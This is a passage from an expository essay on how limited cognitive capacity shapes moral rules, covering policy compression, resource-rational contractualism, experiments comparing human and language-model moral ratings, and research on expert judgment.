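- $s$ is a situation, and $p(s)$ is how often it arises.
- $a$ is an action, and $p(a|s)$ is the probability that the agent takes it in situation $s$.
- $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$.
- $C$ is the agent's capacity.
- $I(S;A)$ is the mutual information between situation and action, which Lai and Gershman call policy complexity.

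Mutual information measures how much we could learn about the situation by seeing what the agent does. If we measure it in bits, its formula is

$$I(S;A) = \sum_s p(s) \sum_a p(a|s) \log_2 \frac{p(a|s)}{p(a)}$$

where $p(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ across all situations. If she does the same thing everywhere, $p(a|s)$ equals $p(a)$, every logarithm is zero, and her policy uses 0 bits.

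The best policy within the limit has the form

$$p(a|s) \propto p(a)\, e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that we scale the probabilities in each situation to add up to 1. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the rewards in the current situation affect the choice, and it increases with capacity. The agent mostly does what she usually does when $\beta$ is close to zero, and chooses the action with the highest reward in that situation when it is large. Since $p(a)$ depends on the policy, we have to find the two together. We guess $p(a)$, calculate the policy, update $p(a)$, and repeat until neither changes.

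### When to tell the truth

Suppose that a woman faces four equally common situations. Telling the truth is right in three of them and concealing it is right in the fourth. She gets 1 point for a right act and 0 for a wrong one. If she always tells the truth, she uses 0 bits and earns 0.75 points on average. If she always does the right thing, she earns 1 point and uses

$$-0.75 \log_2 0.75 - 0.25 \log_2 0.25 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

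She can also do something in between. If $\beta$ is about 2.2, so that $e^\beta = 9$, the formula gives the second policy in this table:

| Policy | Tells the truth when it is right | Tells the truth when it is wrong | Bits | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tell the truth | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.75 |
| Compressed | 97.5% | 32.5% | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Equal rates of error | 90% | 10% | 0.41 | 0.90 |
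| Always do the right thing | 100% | 0% | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The compressed policy gets 60% of the possible improvement over "always tell the truth" with 42% of the bits. Under this policy, the woman seldom conceals something she should reveal, but she often tells the truth when she shouldn't, because she tells the truth most of the time. If she made both kinds of mistake equally often, she would earn the same number of points but need more bits. When $\beta$ falls below about 1.1, she always tells the truth.

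Up to this point, limited capacity has led her towards a short and familiar moral rule. That changes if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the fourth situation involves a violent man who is looking for someone she has hidden, and telling him the truth costs 10 points. All the other points stay the same. "Always tell the truth" now earns

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times (-10) = -1.75$$

"Always conceal" scores 0.25, so it becomes the best rule that ignores the situation, even though it is wrong three times out of four. This example exaggerates the violent man's influence because he makes up a quarter of her cases. With the same 10-point penalty, "always tell the truth" scores higher whenever fewer than one case in twelve involves someone like him.

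If she can use a few bits, the points also determine which distinctions she keeps. Suppose 1% of her conversations are with violent men and another 1% are about surprise parties, where telling the truth only means missing out on 1 point. Either exception alone takes about 0.08 bits. The exception for violent men improves her average by 0.11 points, because she earns 1 instead of losing 10, while the exception for parties improves it by 0.01. If she has enough bits for only one exception, she will make the one for violent men and still tell the truth about surprise parties.

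A common exception can also be worth learning, even when each mistake does little harm. If a tenth of her conversations were about surprise parties, making that exception would take about 0.47 bits and improve her average by 0.1 points. This is about 0.21 points per bit, compared with 0.12 when parties come up in 1% of conversations.

As in Lieder and Griffiths' model of heuristics, capacity affects what the woman does but not how many points each act is worth. She would still prefer to tell the truth in three of the four situations, and would do so if distinguishing the situations took little enough effort. If we saw her conceal the truth in all four, we might wrongly conclude that she didn't care about honesty.

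### People press the familiar key

Lai and Gershman tested the theory on 200 people, who had to learn which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In the first task, one picture came up three times as often as each of the others. When people made mistakes on the rarer pictures, they pressed the correct key for the common picture more often than the other wrong key. The effect was small, at 0.25 standard deviations for one of the rarer pictures and 0.15 for the other.

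In the second task, one key was right for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had another key that paid equally well. Someone who only wanted to earn as much as possible would have no reason to prefer either key. But people pressed the shared key more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

The third task tested the effect of time pressure. Two of the pictures shared a best key, and people had either two seconds or one second to respond. With one second, their policies used less information about the picture and earned less. When they saw the third picture, they more often pressed the key that was right for the other two.

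Random slips alone would have led people to press both wrong keys more often, not just the usual one. Their choices also became more random under time pressure, so the pressure probably both simplified their policies and caused slips. Lai and Gershman acknowledge that most people earned less than the theory's ideal agent would have earned with the same number of bits. Some of the repeated key presses may have been habits of movement.

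The amount of information a person used was moderately consistent across the three tasks, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.57. This could mean that each person has a fairly stable capacity, or that some people put more effort into online experiments than others. People may not always want the simplest policy. Some evidence suggests that in games without explicit rewards, they prefer policies that respond to more of the situation, perhaps because these give them more control.

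In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) gave 75 participants an option that resembles always concealing. The participants saw six pictures, each with its own best key, and could also press a seventh key that paid a small amount whatever the picture. They had to respond within two seconds, one second or half a second. With shorter deadlines, they used fewer different keys and pressed the seventh key more often.

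The theory predicts this, because an agent who can't use any information about the situation should take the action with the highest average value across all situations:

$$V(a) = \sum_s p(s)\, Q(s,a)$$

For the woman who might meet a violent man, $V$ is −1.75 for telling the truth and 0.25 for concealing it. In the experiment, the safe key had the highest $V$, but 13 participants earned less than they would have by pressing it every time. Liu and Gershman suspect that these participants hadn't properly learned what each key paid. Even a very simple policy requires the agent to know which action is safest on average.

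Limited agents may also try to avoid complicated situations. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021), a paper on machine learning, argues that an artificial agent limited to a few bits of information will avoid risky behaviour that requires more, and will prefer surroundings that are easy to predict. Similarly, a person who has trouble keeping track of who knows what might ask her friends not to tell her their secrets. Her rule about secrets could then stay simple without causing many mistakes.

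### Few bits can need a long description

Policy complexity is different from the length that Feldman measured. Shepard's six types each divide eight amoebas into four members and four non-members. If all eight are equally common, a person who classifies them perfectly has a policy complexity of exactly 1 bit for every type. Yet the shortest formula for type I refers to a feature once, while the shortest for type VI does so ten times.

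A policy can also use little information and still take a long time to state. Suppose a woman has 4,000 conversations a year and conceals something in 40 of them, each time for a different reason. Since she makes an exception in only 1% of cases, her policy uses about 0.08 bits per conversation. But to write down her full rule, we would have to list all 40 exceptions. A limit on policy complexity therefore gives her little reason to shorten the list, as long as the exceptions are rare and prevent serious enough mistakes.

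Lai and Gershman distinguish the bits needed to encode and decode a policy from the data needed to learn it and the operations needed to carry it out. Earlier work suggests that compressed policies are also easier to learn, so these quantities may often go together. But the 40 exceptions, which the woman may have needed years of awkward conversations to learn, show that they don't always go together.

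### Heuristics in networks with a length limit

A limit on description length can produce recognisable rules. In 2022, Marcel Binz and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to predict which of two options would score higher, given several cues about each. The training penalised networks whose internal settings took many bits to describe. Two familiar heuristics emerged, although nobody had programmed them into the networks.

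Which rule emerged depended on what information the networks had about the cues. When the cues came ranked by importance, the networks used only one cue, much like take the best. When the only information was whether each cue counted for or against an option, they gave every cue the same weight. Without either kind of information, they combined several cues with different weights. Binz and colleagues then ran three experiments on people, whose choices supported these predictions.

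A rule that gives every cue the same weight is short to state, because a person only has to remember which way each cue points. But she still has to check every cue. If she judges a lie by counting the considerations for and against it, her rule is short but may take a long time to apply. A limit on description length can therefore produce a rule that is hard to use in a hurry.

### Too few cases to learn from

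A learner may also do better with a simple rule when she has plenty of attention and memory. Gigerenzer and Brighton, who reviewed cases in which people judge better with less information, explain many of them by overfitting. A complex rule can fit the cases a person has seen so closely that it also fits their accidents, and then it predicts new cases badly. They divide the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

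$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is the error that remains no matter how many cases the person sees, because her rule is too simple. Variance is the error that comes from the particular cases she happened to see. Noise is variation that no rule could predict.

Suppose a newcomer to an office wants to learn how upset people get when she breaks a promise. On a scale from 0 to 20, friends average 11 and colleagues average 9, but individual reactions vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 4. She could learn one average for everyone or a separate average for each group. If she has seen $n$ broken promises of each kind, her squared error in estimating a group's true average will be

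$$\text{one average: } 1 + \frac{16}{2n} \qquad\qquad \text{separate averages: } \frac{16}{n}$$

A single average for everyone is always wrong by about 1 point, which gives a squared bias of 1, but it draws on twice as many cases. After two cases of each kind, its error is 5, compared with 8 for separate averages. After eight of each, the two methods are equally accurate. After 20 of each, separate averages are better, with an error of 0.8 rather than 1.4.

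Even with perfect recall and unlimited time to think, she would have only four cases to learn from, so this calculation would be the same. If people with little experience hold simple moral rules, the reason may be that they have too few cases to support more complicated ones. Researchers could test this by changing one thing at a time. A learner who lacks cases should keep her simple rule when given more time but refine it when given more cases. If she lacks working memory, more cases may not help.

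In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love challenged the idea that simple rules are accurate because they ignore information. They proved that take the best and counting cues equally are both extreme forms of Bayesian inference, in which a person combines her prior expectations with what she observes. Both heuristics correspond to infinitely strong expectations. With take the best, these expectations make a person ignore how the cues vary together, but she still learns from the data how reliable each cue is. Ordinary regression is at the other extreme, because it estimates the cues' weights entirely from the data. In all their simulations, expectations of intermediate strength did better than either extreme.

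The newcomer can do this too. After two cases of each kind, she could start with the average for everyone and move a fifth of the way towards the separate average for friends or colleagues, which lowers her error from 5 to 4.8. After eight of each, she should move halfway, which gives an error of 1.5, compared with 2 for either average alone. With so little evidence, she should give the difference between friends and colleagues less weight rather than ignore it.

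Parpart and her colleagues set aside the cost of computation, so limited capacity may still matter. To use the compromise, the newcomer has to track three averages and judge how far to move between them, which requires some idea of how much the two groups are likely to differ. Ignoring the difference saves her that work. If she has attention to spare but treats friends and colleagues exactly alike, a lack of cases can't be the whole explanation.

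## When do people go beyond a rule?

A person who has learned a short rule still has to decide when to follow it. Someone who disapproves of queue-jumping may happily let a customer go to the front to exchange a coffee that the café got wrong. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) set out a theory of the same name to explain when people make such exceptions. They propose that people judge routine cases by rules that are easy to apply and switch to more laborious methods when a better verdict is worth the effort.

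### What everyone would agree to

Contractualism is a family of moral theories that base right and wrong on what the people affected would agree to. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, distinguishes two versions. In the one that goes back to Hobbes, self-interested people accept whatever arrangement leaves them all better off, while in the one that goes back to Kant, people bargain as equals who respect one another. Levine and colleagues use the term for both, and their theory describes how people judge rather than how they should.

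People who have to agree won't always choose the greatest total benefit. Suppose that two people are dividing ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. The total is highest, at $20, if the second person gets all ten, but then the first has no reason to agree. The economist John Nash proposed that rational bargainers choose the division that maximises the product of their gains. If the first person gets $x$ tokens, that product is

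$$x \times 2(10 - x)$$

which is largest when $x = 5$. The first person then gets $5 and the second $10, for a total of only $15. Nash's solution also gives less to anyone who badly needs a deal. A worker who will go hungry without a job has to accept a lower wage than one with another offer.

Bargaining over every decision would take far too long. Levine and colleagues think people save effort in two ways. They can imagine the negotiation or remember how an earlier one turned out. They can also agree on a standard that covers many cases, such as a rule about acts ("do not steal") or an understanding about how much each person's welfare counts. On this view, both deontological and utilitarian judgments are shortcuts to the same ideal, whereas Greene traces them to competing processes.

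### One request to jump a queue

Suppose that ten people are queuing for train tickets and each takes a minute to serve. The man at the back will miss his train unless he buys a ticket in the next five minutes, and the following train leaves an hour later. He asks to go first, which would make the other nine wait a minute longer. They could judge his request in any of these ways, listed roughly from cheapest to most costly:

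1. Apply a rule. Under "first come, first served", he waits his turn and misses the train.
2. Follow a precedent. If the queue let a late traveller through last week, he can go first too.
3. Weigh the outcomes. If everyone's time counts equally, the hour he saves outweighs the nine minutes the others lose, so he goes first.
4. Ask what would happen if everybody did the same, which philosophers call universalization. If late travellers are rare, the queue would work as well as before. If half the queue is late every morning, it would break down, so he should wait.
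5. Imagine the negotiation, which psychologists call virtual bargaining. Each person might give up a minute now in return for the same favour when she is late. She could let 59 people through and still come out ahead the first time somebody did it for her.
6. Negotiate. The man explains his problem, and one of the nine replies that if he goes first, she will miss her own train.

Levine and colleagues suggest that remembered rules take the least effort and real negotiation the most, but the order in between is less certain. Guessing how a close friend would answer may take less effort than working out how a decision affects nine strangers. People can also save effort by letting a legitimate representative decide, as Radkani and Saxe propose in *Delegation to legitimate authority as a resource rational mechanism*. The travellers could leave the decision to the ticket clerk.

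The standard "Do what everyone affected would agree to" is short and unifies many moral concerns, but it is very hard to apply. The rules that stand in for it are easy to apply, but people need a lot of them, for queues, promises, property and everything else they regularly disagree about. A mind with unlimited time and information could manage with the one standard, so if the theory is right, limited capacity makes people's everyday morality less unified.

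Levine and colleagues argue that many moral judgments approximate what people would agree to, but this standard may not be one of a person's values. Her judgments could approximate it even if she had never cared about agreement for its own sake. She might care about her friends, her promises and her share of the housework, and have learned to handle each in a way that other people accept.

### When the effort is worthwhile

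A rule can save effort only if it is general enough to use again. Levine and colleagues give the example of a rule against stealing from a woman in a floral dress sitting in a particular café on 7 May. That rule may never lead to a mistake, but nobody will need it twice. The rule "Don't do anything!" covers every case, but it is wrong whenever somebody ought to act. A useful rule is between these extremes, and saves enough effort to make up for its occasional errors.

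Levine and colleagues predict that people will use more effortful methods when the stakes are high or the case is unusual. A simple calculation shows how these two factors combine. Suppose a rule gives the right verdict with probability $r$, a more careful method does so with probability $m$, the right verdict is worth $S$ points more than the wrong one, and the careful method takes $c$ points' worth of extra effort. The careful method is worth using if

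$$(m - r)\,S > c$$

Suppose the rule is right 90% of the time, the careful method is right 98% of the time, and the extra effort subtracts 2 points. The careful method is then worth using only if $S$ is more than 25. In an unusual case, where the rule is right only 60% of the time, $S$ has to be more than about 5. As in the model of policy compression, the person changes her method while still counting the same results as good.

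The theory also predicts that people will question a rule when they expect to gain from a new agreement. Suppose two colleagues want the same vacant office, and the firm normally gives offices to whoever has worked there longest. The newer colleague has a reason to call for a fresh discussion, especially if the firm would struggle without her. She may think hard about the case without caring whether the result is fair, so people who drop a rule don't always care about the standard behind it.

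Levine and colleagues use the COVID-19 pandemic to illustrate how exceptions develop. Early on, many people followed broad rules such as "isolate completely". Later they allowed themselves to meet a small, fixed group of friends, or to take off a mask outdoors or for a sip of water on a plane. We would expect this if people start with a rough rule and refine it where it works badly. But people were also learning more about the virus and getting tired of the restrictions, and either could have produced the same exceptions.

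### How people judge exceptions

People seem to consider what a rule is for when deciding whether to allow an exception. Levine and colleagues observe that a café customer who was given the wrong coffee may be able to skip the queue to replace it, while a customer who is merely in a big hurry may not. Skipping the queue could benefit both equally, so a comparison of benefits doesn't explain the difference. The queue's purpose does explain it, because the queue is meant to make everyone wait about as long for a coffee. The first customer has already waited, but the second wants to avoid waiting at all and so should probably stay in line.

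Awad, Levine and others (2022) studied judgments about breaking rules, and Kwon and others (2023) studied queue-jumping. Wu, Ren and colleagues write in *Resource-rational moral judgment* that such work suggests people decide when breaking a rule is acceptable in several ways, including weighing outcomes, universalization and virtual bargaining. If people only matched cases to a rule, they would treat all queue-jumpers alike.

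In 2020, Levine and another group of colleagues tested universalization and found that many people made judgments that fitted it without being prompted. If one late traveller goes first, the other nine lose a minute each, however many more people would like to do the same. The number of interested people should therefore matter to someone who universalizes, but not to someone who weighs only the effects of this one act. Levine and colleagues say that researchers have so far shown people using universalization to judge single acts. Whether people also use it to choose their rules is still an open question.

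Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, first proposed that people coordinate by working out what they would agree to if they could talk. They tested this with the "Boobytrap game", a variation on the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. People's choices fitted virtual bargaining well and did not fit the standard prediction of game theory, which assumes that each player makes the best response to the other's choice.

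Levine and others later applied the idea of virtual bargaining to moral judgment. Participants judged a case in which someone could earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour could not be reached. A strict rule about property would forbid this no matter how much of the money the neighbour received, and a calculation of total benefit would give little weight to her share. But participants found the act more acceptable if her share was large enough that she would probably have agreed. A model of virtual bargaining predicted their judgments better than models based on rules or welfare did.

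### Raising the stakes

Wu and colleagues tested the prediction about stakes on 200 people, after excluding 20 who misunderstood the story. Each person read one of two stories in either a low-stakes or a high-stakes version, with 50 people in each of the four groups.

In the first story, ten patients are waiting for an urgent-care doctor, and the first in line is never the sickest. The patients' symptoms range from mild to moderate in the low-stakes version and from moderate to severe in the high-stakes version, but the gap in severity between the first patient and the sickest is the same in both. The simple rule is "first come, first served". Comparing what would happen to each patient takes more effort.

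In the second story, a stranger offers a man named Hank money to paint his ten neighbours' front doors blue. The offer is $50,000 in one version and $5 million in the other. The simple rule is to leave other people's property alone, and the harder method is to imagine what the neighbours would accept.

Participants rated how acceptable it would be to follow the rule and how acceptable it would be to break it, from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable). Wu and colleagues gave the same stories and questions to three language models, asking each model every question 50 times. The table shows how the average ratings changed from low to high stakes.

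| Story | Who answered | Following the rule | Breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | People | 5.6 → 4.0 | 4.2 → 5.4 |
| Patients | GPT-4 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.4 → 4.8 |
| Patients | GPT-3.5 | 5.1 → 5.0 | 5.4 → 6.0 |
| Patients | Mixtral-8x7B | 2.0 → 2.1 | 6.5 → 6.3 |
| Doors | People | 6.4 → 5.9 | 4.4 → 5.3 |
| Doors | GPT-4 | 7.0 → 7.0 | 3.3 → 3.8 |
| Doors | GPT-3.5 | 5.8 → 5.4 | 4.9 → 5.3 |
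| Doors | Mixtral-8x7B | 5.0 → 5.0 | 3.5 → 5.1 |

All four human averages moved in the predicted direction. The weakest result is the fall from 6.4 to 5.9 for sending the stranger away. It is statistically significant only because Wu and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction. With an ordinary two-sided test, the p-value would be about 0.1. Even with $5 million on offer, people found it more acceptable for Hank to refuse than to accept.

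People's answers in their own words also changed. When the patients were sicker, more people wanted the doctor to start with someone other than the first in line. When Wu and colleagues asked how much Hank should give his neighbours if he accepted, answers in the $5 million version clustered around half the money, as we would expect if people were imagining a negotiation. In the $50,000 version, the answers were more spread out, and more of them were small sums, perhaps to cover the cost of repainting.

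These results show that the stakes affect people's verdicts, but not that people thought harder. Wu and colleagues don't report any measure of effort, such as how long people took. Someone could have used the same method in both versions and still reached different verdicts. Half of $50,000 would give each neighbour $2,500, while half of $5 million would give each $250,000. A person who imagined the negotiation both times would therefore be much more confident in the second that the neighbours would consent. A person who always compared outcomes might let a moderately ill patient wait but not one who could die.

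The results would also fit threshold deontology, the view that people should follow a rule until the consequences of doing so become bad enough. Someone who thinks this way cares about both the rule and the consequences, and higher stakes can make the consequences outweigh the rule. Wu and colleagues suggest testing their explanation by limiting people's time or encouraging them to think longer. If the change in verdicts depends on effort, it should shrink when people have to hurry. Effort may also explain why mental load changed verdicts in Trémolière and Bonnefon's study when five lives were at stake but not when 500 were. Perhaps people made the extra effort for 500 lives, or perhaps the answer was obvious enough without it.

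### What the language models did

In the story about patients, GPT-4's ratings changed in much the same way as people's. Yet when Wu and colleagues asked it whom the doctor should treat first, it always chose the first in line. Mixtral rated breaking the rule highly in that story whatever the stakes, and always chose another patient. In the story about the doors, its rating for accepting the offer rose sharply, but it almost always gave the neighbours nothing. GPT-3.5 often misunderstood the stories. In the one about patients, it gave a usable rating only 33% of the time for following the rule and 21% for breaking it.

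All three models are now very old, and Wu and colleagues tried only one wording of each story, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. But GPT-4's ratings make the human ratings harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues told the models to answer with a single number, and a language model does about the same amount of computation to produce one number whatever the stakes. Extra effort on the serious cases therefore can't explain why GPT-4's ratings changed. GPT-4 may have picked up the pattern from human writing, but ratings like these clearly aren't enough to show that anyone is trading effort against accuracy.

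A newer test uses the length of a model's output as a rough measure of its effort. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which proposes building AI systems on this theory, reports a test in which researchers prompted models to use different methods of moral reasoning. Models that followed a rule produced little text and did well on easy cases but badly on hard ones. This supports the idea that rules save effort but lead to more errors. It doesn't show that the models can identify when a rule should be dropped, because the researchers chose the method for them.

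### Only a third of people switch

When the stakes rise, people can go beyond a rule more often on average even if most of them don't change how they judge. In *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a probabilistic model of moral judgment to look for differences between people. Participants could judge a case either by a standard rule or by virtual bargaining, which means imagining what two people would agree to. About a third of them followed the rule when the stakes were low and switched to virtual bargaining when they were high. Another third were best described as always following the rule, and the rest as always using virtual bargaining. A model in which people think harder about less important cases did not fit the data.

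The people who switched behaved as the theory predicts, but they were a minority. If the proportions were the same in Wu and colleagues' story about the doors, the average rise of 0.9 points for accepting the offer would come from a third of people moving by 2.7 points and the rest not moving.

The behaviour of the other two groups is harder to explain as a way of saving effort. Those who always bargained did the more demanding thing even when little was at stake. They may find it easy to imagine other people's reactions, so that bargaining takes them little effort. Those who always followed the rule may have needed even higher stakes to reconsider it, or they may have thought it was right.

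### Objections to the theory

In his commentary on the theory, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, June 2026), Kardos argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which method people use. He says it also depends on which kinds of judgment they prefer, and on the lasting influence of judgments they make without working through the case. The two groups in Trujillo and colleagues' study who never switched seem to support him. If preferences determine the method, someone may keep to a rule even with plenty of time and attention to spare.

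Rules also have advantages that don't depend on limited capacity. Levine and colleagues themselves note that other people can easily see whether someone followed a rule, but not how much weight she gave to their welfare. A shopkeeper who never overcharges is easier to trust than one who decides each price on its merits. Even people who could instantly calculate the best act might agree to follow rules so that they could rely on one another.

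Another objection is that other moral ideals fit the same scheme. Sunstein and Baron treat moral rules as rough guides to good consequences, so one could just as well argue that rules, precedents and imagined negotiations are ways to maximise welfare with little thought. Levine and colleagues reply to this kind of theory with the example of promises. A promise normally binds people until both sides agree to drop it, even if breaking it would help one person slightly more than it hurts the other. A utilitarian can answer that people who break promises whenever it seems worthwhile soon lose the benefits of trust. The two theories support so many of the same everyday rules that we learn very little from watching someone follow a rule about which ideal, if either, it serves.

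The ideal of agreement can also support opposite verdicts. In the footbridge case, the large man would surely refuse to let anyone push him. But suppose all six people had to choose a policy before they knew who would be on the bridge and who on the track. Each would have a five-in-six chance of being on the track, so they might well agree to the push. Levine and colleagues mention, as a subject for future research, choosing without knowing one's position, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Until the theory specifies who is bargaining and what they know, almost any verdict on such a case could count as an approximation to agreement.

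Animals and future generations can't negotiate or offer anything in return for better treatment, yet many people think we have duties to them. Levine and colleagues raise the same difficulty about babies and distant disaster victims. They accept that their theory doesn't cover parents' commitment to their own children, which kin selection probably explains. For strangers, they suggest people extend a useful habit too far, like a shopkeeper who is as polite to a tourist he will never see again as to his regulars. People may also treat the powerless well to show others that they would make good partners.

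If the first suggestion is right and concern for animals is only a habit people have stretched too far, those who think about a case more carefully should show less of it, because careful thinking is supposed to correct the errors of a shortcut. If their concern stays the same or grows, it is more likely to be a value of its own, in which case the standard of agreement leaves out something people care about.

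### Has the rule replaced the standard?

If Levine and colleagues are right, a simple rule often stands in for a richer standard, and people set the rule aside when the stakes justify the effort of thinking a case through. A woman who turns queue-jumpers away all year and then lets one through in an emergency has the same values throughout, so her simple behaviour on ordinary days would be poor evidence that her values are simple.

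But she could also come to value the rule for itself. Refusing to make an exception even in an emergency wouldn't alone show this, because she might doubt her ability to guess what the others in the queue would accept, or fear that one exception would lead to many more. The same explanations could apply to the one-third of participants in Trujillo and colleagues' study who always followed the rule.

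One way to find out is to remove the effort the rule is supposed to save. Suppose all nine people ahead of the man with a train to catch tell him they are happy for him to go first. Nobody else will be delayed or hear about it. Nothing is left to imagine or calculate, so anyone using "first come, first served" as a substitute for working out what people would agree to should let him through. Someone who understands all this and still thinks it wrong for him to go first probably cares about the order of the queue itself.

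She may have cared about it all her life, though. To find out whether the rule had replaced the standard, researchers could ask new ticket clerks about this case and ask them again ten years later. Clerks at busy stations never have time to consider exceptions. If they came to reject even an exception that everyone in the queue wanted, while clerks at quiet stations still allowed it, that would be good evidence that lack of time had turned the rule from a shortcut into something they valued.

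## Do experts use more of the context or less?

Long practice could make a ticket clerk apply "first come, first served" more rigidly, or it could teach her when to bend it. Researchers have looked for both effects among chess players, firefighters, nurses, doctors, auditors and magistrates. Some found that the experts responded to details beginners missed, while others found that the experts relied on very few facts and did no better than a short formula. Experts have roughly the same working memory as beginners but far more experience stored in long-term memory. If their judgments take in more of the context, the limit on working memory hasn't kept those judgments simple.

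### From rules to recognition

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, proposed in the 1980s that people acquire a skill in five stages. Learning to drive illustrates them:

1. A novice follows rules that ignore the situation, such as changing gear at a set speed.
2. An advanced beginner also notices things that are hard to define, such as the sound of a straining engine.
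3. A competent driver has more details to deal with than she can handle, so she chooses a goal and attends to what matters for it.
4. A proficient driver sees at once that she is taking a wet bend too fast, but still has to work out what to do.
5. An expert lifts her foot off the accelerator without having to decide.

On this account, people use simple rules because they lack experience, and stop using them as they gain it. But the Dreyfus brothers relied heavily on skilled people's descriptions of what they do, and those descriptions don't show that learners pass through five separate stages.

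Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decisions in working life, found that experts deliberate more than the last stage allows. In 1986, he and two colleagues studied fireground commanders, who direct firefighters at the scene and have no time to list their options. Kahneman and Klein (2009) recall in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. A commander recognised a familiar kind of fire, which brought a plan to mind, and then imagined carrying it out. If the plan seemed to work, he used it. If it had a flaw, he tried to fix it, and if he couldn't easily do so, he moved on to the next most plausible plan. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision.

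Like Simon's house seller, the commander takes the first option that is good enough. He considers very few plans, but he may need many cues to recognise what kind of fire it is, including signs of how the flames will spread and whether the house is about to collapse. The number of plans he considers therefore doesn't measure how much of the context he uses.

Experts often can't list these cues. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Detailed questions about particular incidents brought out a range of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who looks after both has to interpret the same sign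 differently depending on the patient.

The U.S. Army Research Institute notes that novices have fewer past cases to draw on than experts and often come up with explanations more slowly and deliberately. They may be considering less of what matters, even though their slowness may look like thoroughness.

### Chess principles and moral rules

Josh Waitzkin, a former American junior chess champion, has described how a player's rules change as he improves. A beginner learns how each piece moves and what it is worth, and then learns principles for using the pieces together. Once these are automatic, he starts to see exceptions. Rooks work better with bishops than with knights, for example, but a queen tends to work better with a knight than with a bishop. The value of a bishop therefore depends on what else is on the board. Waitzkin writes that "each chess principle loses rigidity", and that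 the exceptions become new principles, which the player practises until they are automatic too.

This gives the player more to learn. A beginner can get by with five values, one for each kind of piece other than the king. If a piece's value also depends on its partners, the player has ten pairs to learn as well, before considering the arrangement of the pawns.

A commenter on Ngo's essay used Waitzkin's account to challenge its view of moral rules. Ngo describes value systematization, in which people come to see their earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. They might settle a conflict between honesty and kindness by deciding that both matter because they promote welfare. The commenter described settling it case by case instead. When a friend asks about a bad haircut, a person can follow whichever rule seems more important there, say kindness, and remember that it won in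 this case. Each such decision slightly shifts the boundary between the two rules. After thousands of them, the person's two short rules could be as fine-grained and full of exceptions as a chess player's.

Another commenter objected that chess has a single correct aim, winning. The exceptions complicate the player's methods but not his aim, and a utilitarian could say the same about exceptions to a rule against lying. The first commenter replied that people learn the same way from losing a game as from feeling that they chose badly. This could plausibly explain how moral rules become more complicated, but someone who has learned all the exceptions might still have only one ultimate value. People can also explain away a guilty conscience more easily than a lost game, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can become an expert in ethics.

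### How stored patterns save attention

A good move can occur to a chess player before he could consciously assess every pair of pieces. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed how memory makes this possible. They gave a master, a good club player and a beginner five seconds to look at a chess position, then had them rebuild it from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on his first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

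Chase and Simon concluded that the chess master remembered familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. If people can hold about four things in mind, a beginner who remembers pieces one by one can remember about 4, while a master who remembers them in groups of four can remember about 16. The experiment had only three participants, and later research found that masters have a small advantage even with random positions, though their advantage with real positions is much larger.

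According to Kahneman and Klein, Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn them. That is roughly 14 to 27 new patterns a day. Most skills take far less practice, and a child doesn't need thousands of examples to tell dogs from cats.

Experts can be interrupted in the middle of a complicated problem and then carry on, which chunks alone don't explain. In 1995, K. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed an explanation they called long-term working memory. In a familiar field, an expert can quickly store new information in long-term memory and keep in mind only a few reminders for retrieving it. One of their examples is a student who practised remembering digits for more than 200 hours. His limit rose from 7 digits to about 80, because he memorised groups of digits as running times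 and arranged the groups in a structure he had practised. His limit with letters was about six.

His working memory had not grown, and his technique was useless outside the task he had practised. Similarly, a nurse who recognises thousands of patterns in sick babies may be no better than other people at judging whether a colleague broke a promise.

If experts rely on stored patterns, they should still perform well when they have little time. Fernand Gobet and Simon studied exhibitions where the world champion Garry Kasparov played several strong opponents at once, with much less time per move than usual. He performed only about 100 rating points below his tournament level. A player rated 100 points above his opponent can expect to score about 64%, so the lack of time did weaken his play. But he still played at grandmaster level, which he couldn't have done with a handful of beginner's rules.

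### Experts who use fewer facts

James Shanteau, a psychologist who studied auditors and livestock judges, argued in *How Much Information Does an Expert Use? Is It Relevant?* (1992) that experts differ from beginners mainly in which information they use, and he doubted that they generally use more of it. In one study he discussed, auditors and accounting students judged whether items in a company's accounts were important enough to report. The students weighed several facts, while the experienced auditors relied mainly on how much each item affected net income.

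Reyna and Lloyd (2006), in *Physician Decision Making and Cardiac Risk*, found a similar difference in medicine. Groups of students and physicians who knew different amounts about heart disease judged nine imaginary patients at three levels of risk. The more knowledgeable groups relied on fewer kinds of information but distinguished the levels of risk better, and they separated the decision categories more sharply, in an all-or-none way. But all the groups made similar errors about the probability that at least one of two things is true, which can't be lower than the probability of either one alone.

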